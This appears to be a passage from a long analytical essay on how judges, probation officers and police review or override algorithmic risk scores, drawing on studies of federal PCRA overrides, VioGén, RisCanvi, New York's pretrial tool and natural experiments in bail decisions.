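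Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. It also said its doctors do not reject claims without examining them. In a later motion to dismiss a lawsuit, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna said the suits were based on a misunderstanding of how the process works and when Cigna uses it.

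Six patients brought that lawsuit in California in July 2023 and want to represent others as a class. According to Cigna's formal answer (2025), the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits and all the remaining claims of three of the six. In the same answer, Cigna denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests) survived. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and the two sides were coordinating witness interviews with a similar suit in Connecticut. The court had not yet decided how the doctors reviewed claims.

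### Judges who pick when to use the score

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large US criminal courts. His questions included when they found risk scores more or less useful and how they discussed them in court. He also interviewed 46 prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. People who worked in these courts told him that a hearing could last from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often about five.

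The judges said they used the scores in some cases and set them aside in others. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Miller, advised following the tool when a judge was going to release the person without conditions anyway, but said that judges sometimes had to depart from it in other cases. Judge Williams found scores useful when they were very high or very low. Judge Brown said he looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed. But he also said that when he was in a hurry, he went straight to the number and used it to guess what the prosecutor would ask for. The same judge can evidently make a full check or a surrogate check depending on how much time he has.

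Most of the judges thought it acceptable to depart from a score that did not fit their own view of a serious charge. Esthappan watched Judge Garcia follow a standard script to rule on six cases in half an hour. In the seventh, police had accused a man of felony battery involving a gun with an extended magazine. While his lawyer was arguing for release based on his low score, Garcia interrupted and ordered detention, saying the nature of the charge outweighed the score. She had told Esthappan months earlier how much such weapons worried her.

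This looks like a surrogate check, because she made up her mind before the lawyer had finished. But the weapon is relevant to how dangerous someone is, and she may have read the rest of the file before the hearing. In another of her examples, she rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. She considered the person's age, the amount of the drug and what had produced the score. Her answers suggest that for some charges she decides on the charge alone, and for others she looks further.

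Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores to justify harsh decisions and ignored them when they were inconvenient. The interviews support the claim about selective use better than the claim about harshness. Judge Hall said he sometimes cited a score to justify releasing someone whom a victim wanted locked up, and Garcia helped the 62-year-old defendant by ignoring a score. The claim about harshness rests more on what judges feared. Several dreaded news coverage if a person they released went on to hurt someone, and Esthappan found no comparable public backlash for detaining a person who posed little risk. That matches the effort model's prediction that reviewers will look harder for reasons to be strict. But he acknowledges that his study does not systematically measure how these habits affect who goes free.

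### What Virginia's judges reported

A survey with a good response rate can give a better idea of how widespread an attitude is than interviews with 27 judges. For *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) posted a questionnaire to all 161 of Virginia's circuit court judges, and 85 replied anonymously. The survey was about the state's Nonviolent Risk Assessment, which covers drug and property offenders whom the sentencing guidelines would send to jail or prison. If an offender scores below a cut-off, the tool recommends an alternative, such as probation or treatment.

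About eight in ten judges said they were familiar with the tool, and a similar share thought sentences for these offenders should take the risk of reoffending into account. About half said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, and another third said they usually did, though one judge compared using the tool to consulting psychics. About half said they relied equally on the tool and their own experience, and about a third said they relied mainly on their experience.

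Considering a recommendation often did not mean following it. In the 2016 financial year, Virginia's judges gave an alternative sentence to only 42% of the 3,396 offenders whom the tool rated low risk, and to 23% of those it rated higher risk. For low-risk offenders, individual judges' rates ranged from 7% to 85%. The survey answers alone would suggest that the tool mattered much more than these rates do, although natural experiments are a better way to measure its effect.

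The judges had a reason on the merits for departing from the tool. Seven in ten rated the alternatives in their area less than adequate, and three-quarters said having more would change their sentencing. One wrote that the local mental health service took thirteen weeks to arrange a first interview. Recommending treatment does little for an offender who can't get it. Garrett and Monahan compared this explanation with data on local services and found that judges used alternatives more where treatment was more available. This is only a correlation, but it makes the judges' explanation more credible than their testimony alone would. A judge who often overrides a tool may therefore be responding to a fact the tool leaves out.

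Training may explain some of the variation. New judges received two slides about the tool in a 26-slide presentation. Garrett and Monahan also asked judges about a rule that would require written reasons for refusing a low-risk offender an alternative. Six in ten thought it would lead to more alternatives, but two-thirds opposed it, and one complained that it would take 3 to 10 minutes per case. Written reasons can be superficial too. When Kentucky required judges to explain why they had imposed cash bail on lower-risk defendants, some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger".

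### Intuition and override

In 2007, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich proposed the "intuitive-override" model, in which judges usually decide by intuition but can correct themselves by deliberating. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021), in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, suggest that a risk score could prompt a judge to deliberate. For example, a judge who feels that Hall is dangerous would see his moderate scores and stop to ask why they differ from her impression.

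DeMichele and colleagues used the model to interpret interviews but did not test it. They interviewed judges for 45 to 90 minutes each in three US cities that had adopted the PSA early, but do not report how many judges took part. They asked the judges how they defined risk, what they thought of risk tools, and whether they saw racial bias in the tools.

The judges wanted to know the story behind a case. They looked for weapons, injuries, earlier violence, the victim's statement and repeated missed hearings, and at how these facts fitted together. For example, someone who had missed many hearings might have an addiction or a mental illness. This is much closer to judging the merits than listening for a man's voice, and it is how a judge would come across Hall's hospital letter. All the judges found some value in the PSA, but those who liked it most tended to say it confirmed decisions they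 had already reached. They thought it would be more useful to less experienced colleagues.

In these accounts, judges usually follow their intuition over the score, but the model requires the score to prevail when the two conflict. A score can't correct a judge who consults it only for confirmation. One judge did describe such a conflict, finding it hard to accept releasing someone charged with a serious burglary when data from a million cases indicated little risk. The remark doesn't show whether the judge changed the decision.

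Reviewers' self-reports are particularly unreliable on accuracy. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%. The study did not measure any of these figures, and the judge could not have learned them from experience because of the selective labels problem.

The officers and the judges describe nearly opposite failures. The officers said they had stopped looking at the case, so their review would have missed almost all of Lavender's mistakes about men. The judges still look at the case but treat the score as optional support, so they can correct the tool's mistakes but may also keep their own. In Hall's case, a reviewer like B. would approve level 2 after glancing at one feature. A judge who uses scores selectively might cite the PSA if she already wanted level 2, or announce level 3 "despite the risk score"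 if the charge troubled her. She could say either one in court whether or not she had read the hospital letter.

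## What records of overrides show

Agency records can help show whether reviewers' changes improved decisions if they include the tool's risk level, the level an official chose instead, and any later arrest. Researchers have compared all three for people under supervision in the United States and Canada. The public figures on the Spanish tools and New York's judges are less detailed and mostly show how often the human decision matched the recommendation.

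### Federal probation officers

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the largest of these comparisons. It covers 259,571 people under US federal supervision whom officers first assessed with the PCRA between August 2012 and July 2017. The PCRA uses 15 items to score a person from 0 to 18, and the score falls into one of four levels: low (0–5), low/moderate (6–9), moderate (10–12) or high (13 or more). The researchers then checked whether police had arrested each person for a new felony or misdemeanour within two years.

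Officers overrode the level for 27,480 people, or 10.6%. In 12,321 cases they relied on a policy that allowed overrides for sex offences, and in 1,931 they relied on similar policies for severe mental illness, persistent violence, or young people with long criminal records. The other 13,228 overrides were discretionary, and officers had to write a full justification for each. A supervisor had to approve every override.

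About 99% of the overrides raised the person's level. Police rearrested 16.9% of the people whom officers moved into the top level, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. If the officers had been spotting danger that the tool missed, the people they moved there should have been unusually likely to reoffend.

The overrides also made the levels worse at ranking the people concerned. For discretionary overrides, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63. For overrides based on a sex offence, it fell from 0.66 to 0.51, which is barely better than guessing.

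### How one label erases a ranking

The second fall is so steep because of where officers put people with a sex offence.

| Level | People, by PCRA score | People, after override | Rearrested, by PCRA score | Rearrested, after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,596 | 0 | 6.5% | – |
| Low/moderate | 4,201 | 196 | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Moderate | 2,523 | 623 | 25.0% | 10.8% |
| High | 1 | 11,502 | – | 13.8% |

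The AUC counts a tie, meaning a pair of people with the same level, as half right. If everyone has the same level, the AUC is therefore exactly 0.5. The counts in the table imply that about 31% of the pairs were ties before the overrides and 89% afterwards.

The AUC would have fallen even if all 12,321 people had been extremely dangerous, so the fall does not prove that the officers were wrong to be strict. But they could have been strict and kept both the ranking and the AUC the same by raising everyone one level. Instead, they moved people to the top level almost regardless of where they started: 90% of those who scored low, 94% of those who scored low/moderate, and everyone who scored moderate.

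If reviewers were checking the offence instead of the decision, the records would look like this, with the same answer even when the rest of the file varies. The published percentages also imply that about nine in ten people whose current conviction was for a sex offence received some kind of override.

The policy let officers place anyone convicted of a sex offence in the top supervision level, whatever the score. The surrogate therefore came from a rule, and it would be unfair to conclude that thousands of officers each took the same shortcut. The policy's defenders doubted that a general tool like the PCRA worked for this group. Many officers also believed that people convicted of sex offences could not be treated, and that it was better to be cautious. Later research found that the PCRA does predict rearrests in this group, and that police rearrest many of its members less often than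 other people under supervision. The federal system then changed the policy, and officers must now finish a thorough background investigation before they assign a supervision level. The figures in the table predate that change.

### The reasons officers gave

Discretionary overrides are a better test of the officers' own judgment, because no policy required them. These overrides did less damage, but they still made the ranking worse. At the bottom of the scale, they reversed it. Police rearrested 9.7% of the people officers placed in the low level and 7.6% of those in low/moderate, although the first group had only 175 people.

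The most common reason for a discretionary override was a problem with drugs or alcohol, which officers gave in 25% of cases. Mental health came next at 14%, followed by violence and failure to comply with supervision, each at 12%. More than half of the reasons concerned factors the PCRA already measures, such as drug use, criminal record, employment and associates.

Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting. Hall's judge would be double-counting if she moved him up to level 3 because he had missed a hearing, since that hearing has already added points to both of his scores. The reason sounds good because the fact is true and relevant, but the recommendation already reflects it.

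Cohen and colleagues also consider a more charitable reading, that the officers may have thought the PCRA counted an addiction but gave it too little weight. Many officers wrote at length about the drugs a person had used and the treatment the person had failed to seek. A few points on a scale cannot capture that much detail, and an officer who knows it might well make a better prediction, but on average the officers' predictions were worse than the PCRA's.

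Officers made some overrides for reasons other than predicted risk. They cited location monitoring in 9% of discretionary cases, apparently because it makes more work and they wanted the supervision level to reflect that. Raising a level for this reason lowers the AUC even though the officer hasn't misjudged the person's risk.

The written justification and the supervisor's approval did not prevent any of this. A supervisor who reads "long history of drug abuse" sees a sensible reason, and would notice the double-counting only if she compared that reason with the items in the score. Both safeguards also applied only when an officer departed from the PCRA's level, so it was easier to agree with the tool than to disagree, whether or not the officer had read the file.

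### Serious crimes and close supervision

The study counts every rearrest equally, whether for shoplifting or rape. This is a weakness because an agency might reasonably watch someone with a 5% chance of committing a serious crime more closely than someone with a 20% chance of committing a minor one.

Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, used Canadian data to look separately at different kinds of reoffending by people convicted of sex offences. Of these people, 44.1% reoffended in some way, 12.3% violently and 3.7% sexually. The LS/CMI ranked their risk about equally well for all three, with AUCs of 0.77, 0.74 and 0.74. Overrides made its predictions worse, especially for this group, because assessors raised the risk level too far and relied on characteristics unrelated to risk. According to Cohen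 and colleagues, overrides worsened predictions on every measure of reoffending. The seriousness of sex offences may justify watching the whole group more closely, but the score still helped predict who was likely to commit another.

A harder problem is that the overrides may have changed the outcome. People at a higher level get closer supervision, which might prevent some crimes. If it does, the officers could have been right about who was dangerous, and the supervision could have kept the rearrest rate low.

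Cohen and colleagues reply that the total rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted supervision levels. Both totals count the same 27,480 people, each of whom was supervised at only one level. Sorting them by a different label afterwards does not change how many the police rearrested, so the totals would be equal whether the extra supervision had prevented no crimes or a thousand. To settle the question, we would need to know how many of these people would have been rearrested under their original level, which nobody observed.

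The study also matched people who had an override with similar people who did not. At the same final supervision level, those with an override had about 60% lower odds of rearrest. Part of that difference is expected, because someone an officer moved up to "high" will usually have a lower score than someone who reached "high" on points alone. An earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments made a fairer comparison, between people with the same original level, and found similar rearrest rates with and without an override. Either the officers spotted no extra risk, or they spotted some and the closer supervision offset it.

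This objection weakens the finding on sex offences less than the others. Since 93% of that group ended up in the top level, their supervision should have been much the same. Yet police rearrested 25.0% of those who had scored moderate and only 6.5% of those who had scored low. Differences in supervision cannot easily explain that gap, so the PCRA score was still separating people whom the override had grouped together. The discretionary overrides left people at several levels, so differences in supervision might explain some or all of the smaller fall in AUC there.

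### Other tools and other places

Studies of other tools show a result similar to the federal one for the PCRA. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools for adults and young people. In the studies that reported separately on people whose level had changed, the pooled AUC fell from 0.674 before the override (95% confidence interval 0.638 to 0.711) to 0.593 after it (0.540 to 0.646). Pooling makes chance a less likely explanation, but the doubt about supervision remains whenever the new level affects how officials treat the person.

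Assessors in Ontario behaved much like the US officers. In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) studied 40,539 people and found that assessors overrode the risk level in 15.4% of cases. Of these overrides, 94.1% raised the level. The override rate varied with the person's gender, race and offence. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

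Strictness can't be the whole explanation, though. Cohen and colleagues describe a Canadian study of 3,646 people in which assessors changed the level for only 237, lowering it for 144 and raising it for 93. The AUC for those people still fell. It also fell in another study they cite, of 11,008 young people in Ohio, but that drop was not statistically significant.

Some of these researchers had a stake in the tools. Lowenkamp was the lead author of the study that described how the PCRA was built, and Wormith received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI. Researchers with such a stake may be more inclined to believe that departing from a tool does harm. But the same pattern appears across several tools and research teams, and readers can check the federal study's arithmetic from its raw counts.

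Human judgment does better under structured professional judgment, in which an assessor considers a set list of risk factors one at a time and then forms an overall view without using a formula. Chevalier (2017) pooled studies of such tools and found that assessors' overall ratings predicted about as well (AUC 0.701) as adding up the items (AUC 0.698). When she put both into the same model, the ratings added some information that the totals lacked. People can evidently improve on a score, at least when they have to go through the whole case before deciding.

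### VioGén and RisCanvi

It is unclear whether Spanish police still keep VioGén's risk level in 95% of cases. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, a group that studies the social effects of technology, gives that figure. Officials gave about the same one to reporters for The New York Times' *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024), but the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* traces the figure to a 2014 study. Police habits may have stayed the same for ten years, or officials may have been repeating an old number. Either way, the figure describes the system before Spain's Ministry of the Interior introduced a new protocol in 2025.

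Eticas concludes from the 95% that the algorithm, in effect, decides which women get protection. The legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal blames automation bias for professionals' deference to VioGén and RisCanvi. Both may be right, but the percentage cannot show it. The officer who reviews the result has usually filled in the form as well, and her own view of the danger may affect how she records an unclear answer. When she then accepts VioGén's level, she is partly agreeing with her own earlier judgment. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers about how officers use the tool because nobody has done the studies.

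In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer answered VioGén's 35 questions, the result was "low", and the police accepted it. Neighbours had heard her screams, but they told The New York Times that the police never interviewed them. Seven weeks later, her husband killed her. An officer could have reread the form without finding the gap, because what the neighbours had heard was not on it. A count of overrides does not distinguish her case from one in which an officer spoke to every neighbour and found no reason to change the level.

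The officers may have had little time for such enquiries. A police union told the newspaper that in some places one officer is assigned to more than 100 victims.

Judges can act as a second check only if they look beyond the score. In 2016, a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing VioGén's rating of "negligible" risk and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Other judges may be more independent. One in Malaga told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women whom VioGén rates as low or negligible risk.

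The 95% figure for RisCanvi is weaker still because it is an estimate, not a published count. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, gave it to AlgorithmWatch in an interview. About 100 of the 750 people who worked with the tool were "validators", who compared its result with the information their colleagues had entered.

RisCanvi makes mistakes that validators could look for. Singh and Castillo (2026) report in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that an external audit found a high rate of false negatives. They also found that most inmates go longer than the intended six months between evaluations, so a validator may be approving a level based on old information. According to Euronews (2024), the audit found that the tool failed to flag inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison as likely to reoffend. A validator who knew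 this could take a second look at every such inmate, but we can't tell from the agreement rate whether any validators do.

### New York's judges

New York City's judges depart from their tool far more often. Its Release Assessment scores people from 0 to 25, with higher scores for those more likely to return to court, and either recommends release without bail or supervision, recommends against it, or leaves all options open. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without bail or supervision for 88% of people. Whether the judge ordered it depended heavily on the charge.

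| Charge | Released without conditions when the tool recommended it | The same, for people with a perfect score of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 39% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 71% |
| Misdemeanour | 83% | 95% |

Under New York law, the purpose of these decisions is to ensure that people return to court, and judges may not detain people to protect the public. Among people with a perfect score, 96% attend every court date. Earlier research found that people facing violent felony charges are more likely to return than others, even after adjusting for other differences. The charge is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will return, and the tool already partly accounts for it by requiring a higher score to recommend release in violent felony cases.

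This looks like a surrogate check, particularly for weapons charges, where judges followed only 11% of recommendations for release. But the law requires judges to consider certain factors, which since 2022 have included any history of using or possessing a firearm and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. A judge who focuses on a gun may therefore be following the statute. Judges also did not always decide on the charge alone, because their release rates rose with the score. In violent felony cases recommended for release, they released 39% of people with a perfect score, 29% of those with 23 or 24 points, and 17% of those with 19 to 22.

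Like the federal officers, New York's judges seemed to count some factors twice. They were less likely to follow a recommendation for release if the person had earlier warrants, recent convictions or no fixed address, although the score already includes criminal record and housing. This may have widened racial gaps. The tool recommended release for almost equal shares of Black and white people charged with violent felonies, but judges followed the recommendation for 26% of Black people and 43% of white people. Allowing for criminal record, housing and other factors reduced the gap from 17 percentage points to 9. Goh and colleagues did not have the exact charge or the details of the allegation, so they could not tell how much of the remaining gap came from differences between the cases.

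An agreement rate can be a misleading measure of how much judges trust a tool. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges were more likely than judges in other boroughs to release people, whatever the tool recommended. They followed 72% of recommendations for release, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. When the tool recommended against release, they followed it only 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 97% in the other boroughs. Much of their agreement may be baseline agreement, which would have occurred without any recommendation.

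Goh and colleagues could not tell whether the judges had considered the recommendations at all, so they use the word "alignment", which implies nothing about the judges' intentions. Press coverage was less careful. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* describes the judges as overruling recommendations that some of them may never have read.

### Reading an override rate

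The New York and Spanish figures are hard to interpret because an override rate mixes good changes with bad ones:

override rate = (share of recommendations that are wrong × catch rate) + (share that are right × share of those wrongly changed).

Careful review and random choice can produce the same override rate. If a tool is wrong in 20% of cases and officials override it in 10%, they may have studied every file, caught half of the errors and left all the correct recommendations alone. But they could instead have picked one case in ten at random, which would catch a tenth of the errors and override correct recommendations in 8% of all cases.

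A very low override rate limits how many errors people can be catching, because the share they catch can't be higher than the override rate divided by the tool's error rate. The Catalan newspaper Ara reports that government sources put RisCanvi's success rate at 75% to 80%. If that means 20% to 25% of its results are wrong, and staff change 5% of results, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. Missing the rest may not be negligence, because many of the errors will involve future events that no validator could have foreseen.

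The same limit applies to targets for override rates. Cohen and colleagues cite advice from tool developers that officials should override no more than 10% of assessments, and perhaps no more than 2% or 3%. If a tool is wrong in 20% of cases, reviewers held to a 2% cap could correct at most a tenth of its errors. A cap would probably still have improved the federal officers' results, since their overrides made the ranking worse, but it would hinder a reviewer who would have found Hall's hospital letter.

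Cohen and colleagues advise against a complete ban on overrides. Officers who cannot change a risk level might change the answers that produce it, scoring a person more harshly until the tool gives the level they want. The agency's records would then show perfect agreement with the tool, although the officers would still be making the decisions.

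## Natural experiments with judges and caseworkers

Override records cannot show how the same people would have fared without the tool or with a different official. A randomised trial could show this, but few courts have run one. Economists instead look for natural experiments, in which ordinary administration happens to create a fair comparison. For example, if a court gives each case to whichever judge is on duty, two judges will see much the same mix of people over a few years, so a lasting difference in their results probably comes from the judges. If a legislature changes a rule overnight, the people arrested just before and just after will be much alike, so a sudden shift in decisions probably comes from the rule.

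### Judges against their algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used chance assignment to test whether judges improve on a tool when they override it. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The city's tool scores each person from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of rearrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for rearrest, which is about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, with or without regular check-ins. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

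This court's judges are unusually easy to assess. By law, they may consider only whether a person is likely to miss court or be arrested again, so there is an agreed measure of success. They usually decide from a written report before the hearing, then announce the decision over a video link in less than five minutes. The report gives the tool's scores, the facts behind them, and facts the tool does not use, such as the person's address and the details of the charge. Angelova and colleagues obtained these reports, so they could see nearly everything the judges had seen. In such a court, Hall's hospital letter would probably arrive too late to help him.

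The selective labels problem still makes it hard to compare the judge's decisions with the tool's. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 people, and 14 of those 80 (17.5%) miss court or commit a new offence. The tool could also have released 80 people, those with the lowest scores. To know whether its choices would have been better, we need to know how all 80 would have behaved, but the judge detained some of them.

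Other judges' decisions can help fill in the missing outcomes. Suppose that judges who release 90% of people with those low scores see misconduct in 12% of the people they release, and judges who release 95% see it in 13%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 14%. Because courts assign judges at random, 14% is an estimate for the whole low-scoring group, including the people our judge detained. She therefore did 3.5 percentage points worse than the tool would have.

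Angelova and colleagues drew lines like this at many different cut-off scores, which allowed them to compare each judge with the tool at her own release rate:

judge's effect = misconduct rate among the people she released − estimated misconduct rate if the tool had released the same number.

Matching the release rates keeps the comparison fair to both lenient and strict judges. A judge who overrides the tool only because she wants to release more people, but ranks them by risk exactly as it does, scores the same as the tool. Chance assignment also greatly narrows the estimated share of judges who do worse than the tool. Without it, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in detention, and that share could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

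Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better, and they repeat these figures in the *Review of Economic Studies* version of their paper. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Taken at face value, these rates mean the judges detained people who posed less risk, on average, than those they released, but the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

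The most quotable result, that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had picked people at random, is also the least secure. The share falls to 41% without an adjustment for when each judge was on duty, and to 20% if only missed court dates count. With the same two changes, the share of judges who did worse than the tool is 97% and 76%, respectively, so the comparison with the tool is much more robust than the one with random selection.

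The 10% figure for judges who did better calls for the same caution, because its standard error is about six points and the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. But the differences between judges were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for statistical noise.

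### What the weaker judges responded to

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify which judges were in the best 10%. To compare stronger and weaker judges, Angelova and colleagues therefore put a judge in the stronger group unless they were at least 90% sure that she did worse than the tool. This group handled about a fifth of the cases and probably included some judges who did slightly worse than the tool.

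The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar scores, so an auditor who looked only at override rates could not have told them apart. They also treated the facts that the tool uses, such as criminal record and probation status, in much the same way. Years of experience, political party and a law degree made no statistically significant difference to which group someone was in. Police work was the only background that did. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

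They differed over facts that the tool leaves out. The table shows how much the chance of release changed with each fact, among people with the same risk score and otherwise similar reports.

| Fact in the judge's report | Stronger judges | Weaker judges | Did it predict misconduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address in another state | −3.3 points | −9.1 points | Not much |
| No telephone number | −6.4 points | −9.6 points | Not much |
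| Violent charge involving an adult victim | −4.4 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| Aggravating factor noted by a pretrial officer | −0.5 points | +2.3 points | Yes |

The weaker judges reacted almost three times as strongly to an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of misconduct. They reacted less to a violent charge or an officer's warning, which did predict it. An address is quick to read and sounds relevant to whether someone will return to court, so it is a natural surrogate. The court had told its judges not to decide a case solely on where the person lives. These data come closer than any other court data to showing reviewers making a surrogate check.

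In this city, the better judges gave violent charges more weight than the worse judges did. This contrasts with the example of Hall's judge, who was in danger of deciding everything on the word "assault". A feature that is easy to check can still be informative, so a reviewer who has learned to distrust every obvious feature will ignore some useful ones.

The table supports only cautious conclusions. Angelova and colleagues compared the groups on 21 features, and three of the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. The difference for telephones was not significant. They also say which features predicted misconduct but don't publish the figures. Only 3% of defendants had an out-of-state address, so even a serious overreaction to it could not do much harm across the whole caseload.

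Habits of this kind seem to explain only a minority of the added misconduct. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the weaker judges' decisions from the tool's inputs and other facts the researchers had coded from the reports. These judges raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points compared with the tool. Their predictable habits accounted for only about 1 point of that, and decisions the model could not predict accounted for the other 2.5. A judge who always detains people from out of state is easy to predict, so the effect of a shared surrogate check should be part of the 1 point.

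Some of those decisions may still have rested on surrogate checks. The model grouped the weaker judges together, so if one distrusted people from out of state and another distrusted people without a telephone, part of each judge's habit would have looked like noise. An auditor looking for surrogate checks would do better to study each judge separately if she has enough cases.

Other people's crimes also affected the judges' decisions. After hearing the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while already on release, the weaker judges lowered their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the stronger judges barely changed theirs. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case had no bearing on later defendants. Among all the judges, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by a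 statistically insignificant 0.7 for white ones. This resembles the substitution that Kahneman describes: the judge means to estimate how likely the next defendant is to offend, but instead assesses how easily a disaster comes to mind.

The stronger judges seem to have paid more attention to people's circumstances. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money. They were also more likely to order drug treatment or supervision, while the weaker judges more often set money bail, without any information in the report on what the person could afford. If treatment and supervision help people stay out of trouble, the stronger judges may have got better results by helping the people they released rather than by choosing better whom to release. That would be good judging, but it would not show that they had caught the tool's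 mistakes.

### The pull of the current charge

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on arrests in New York City and compared its predictions with judges' decisions. They found that the judges put too much weight on the current charge, a surrogate much closer to the one in Hall's case. The judges tended to treat high-risk people as low-risk if the charge was minor, and low-risk people as high-risk if it was serious.

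These judges never saw the model's predictions, so the finding is about how judges decide on their own, not how they review a recommendation. But a judge who already relies on the charge is likely to do the same when reviewing a recommendation. The pattern also looks much like the one in New York's more recent records, where releases depended heavily on the charge even among people with a perfect score.

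The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city gave violent charges less weight than their colleagues did. This can be consistent with the finding of Kleinberg and colleagues, because they compared judges with a statistical model, while the table compares one group of judges with another. All the judges in the table might give some charges too much weight. Judges in different courts may also favour different surrogates, in which case an auditor cannot assume that the charge is the one to look for.

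### A recommendation as cover

None of this explains why a judge would follow a recommendation she would not have chosen herself, but a rule change in Kentucky provides some evidence. When someone was arrested there, a court officer telephoned a judge and described the case. The officer could also give a risk level from a tool that awarded 0 to 24 points. The level was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a new law recommended that people with a low or moderate level not have to post money for their release. The tool still calculated the points and levels in the same way.

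Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, so nobody can tell which of them changes judges' behaviour. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in bail law to separate the two effects. The new law recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases, while judges had been granting it in 32%.

Albright compared people on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law took effect, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above. Part of this gap came from the labels "moderate" and "high", and part arose because people just above the line more often had a felony conviction. The differences in labels and convictions also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, which can be attributed to the recommendation.

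Some of the 6.2 percentage points might come from judges who were using the risk level for the first time, since the law required them to consider it and they could previously ignore it. Albright checked this at the line between scores of 5 and 6, where the level changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The gap there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9). Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of people just above the line avoided money bail, so this is an increase of 30 to 40%.

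That increase directly measures deference. The judges had the same facts and risk level as before, and some of them decided differently because a recommendation was now attached. Their deference was limited, though, since they still set money bail for most people just below the line.

If a recommendation worked only by giving judges information, it should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level. Albright tested this further with people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk points at all. A judge can easily see without a tool that such a person is low-risk. Yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

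Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects the judge from blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that she did what the state advised. But a judge who departs from the advice is more exposed to blame than she would be without it. In Milwaukee, a man freed on low bail committed a lethal crime, and a district attorney faced calls for his removal partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. Fear of blame might also explain why the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after a shocking case, since the public may watch lenient judges more closely at such times.

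This fits the effort model's prediction that reviewers respond to the personal consequences of a mistake. But Albright's data rule out only the idea that recommendations work purely as information, which leaves explanations other than blame. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, so following it took slightly less effort. Some judges may also have thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes. Blame is the most natural of the three explanations, but we can't distinguish between them from the size of the jump.

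In an earlier draft, Albright (2023) found that the recommendation also widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed it more than others.

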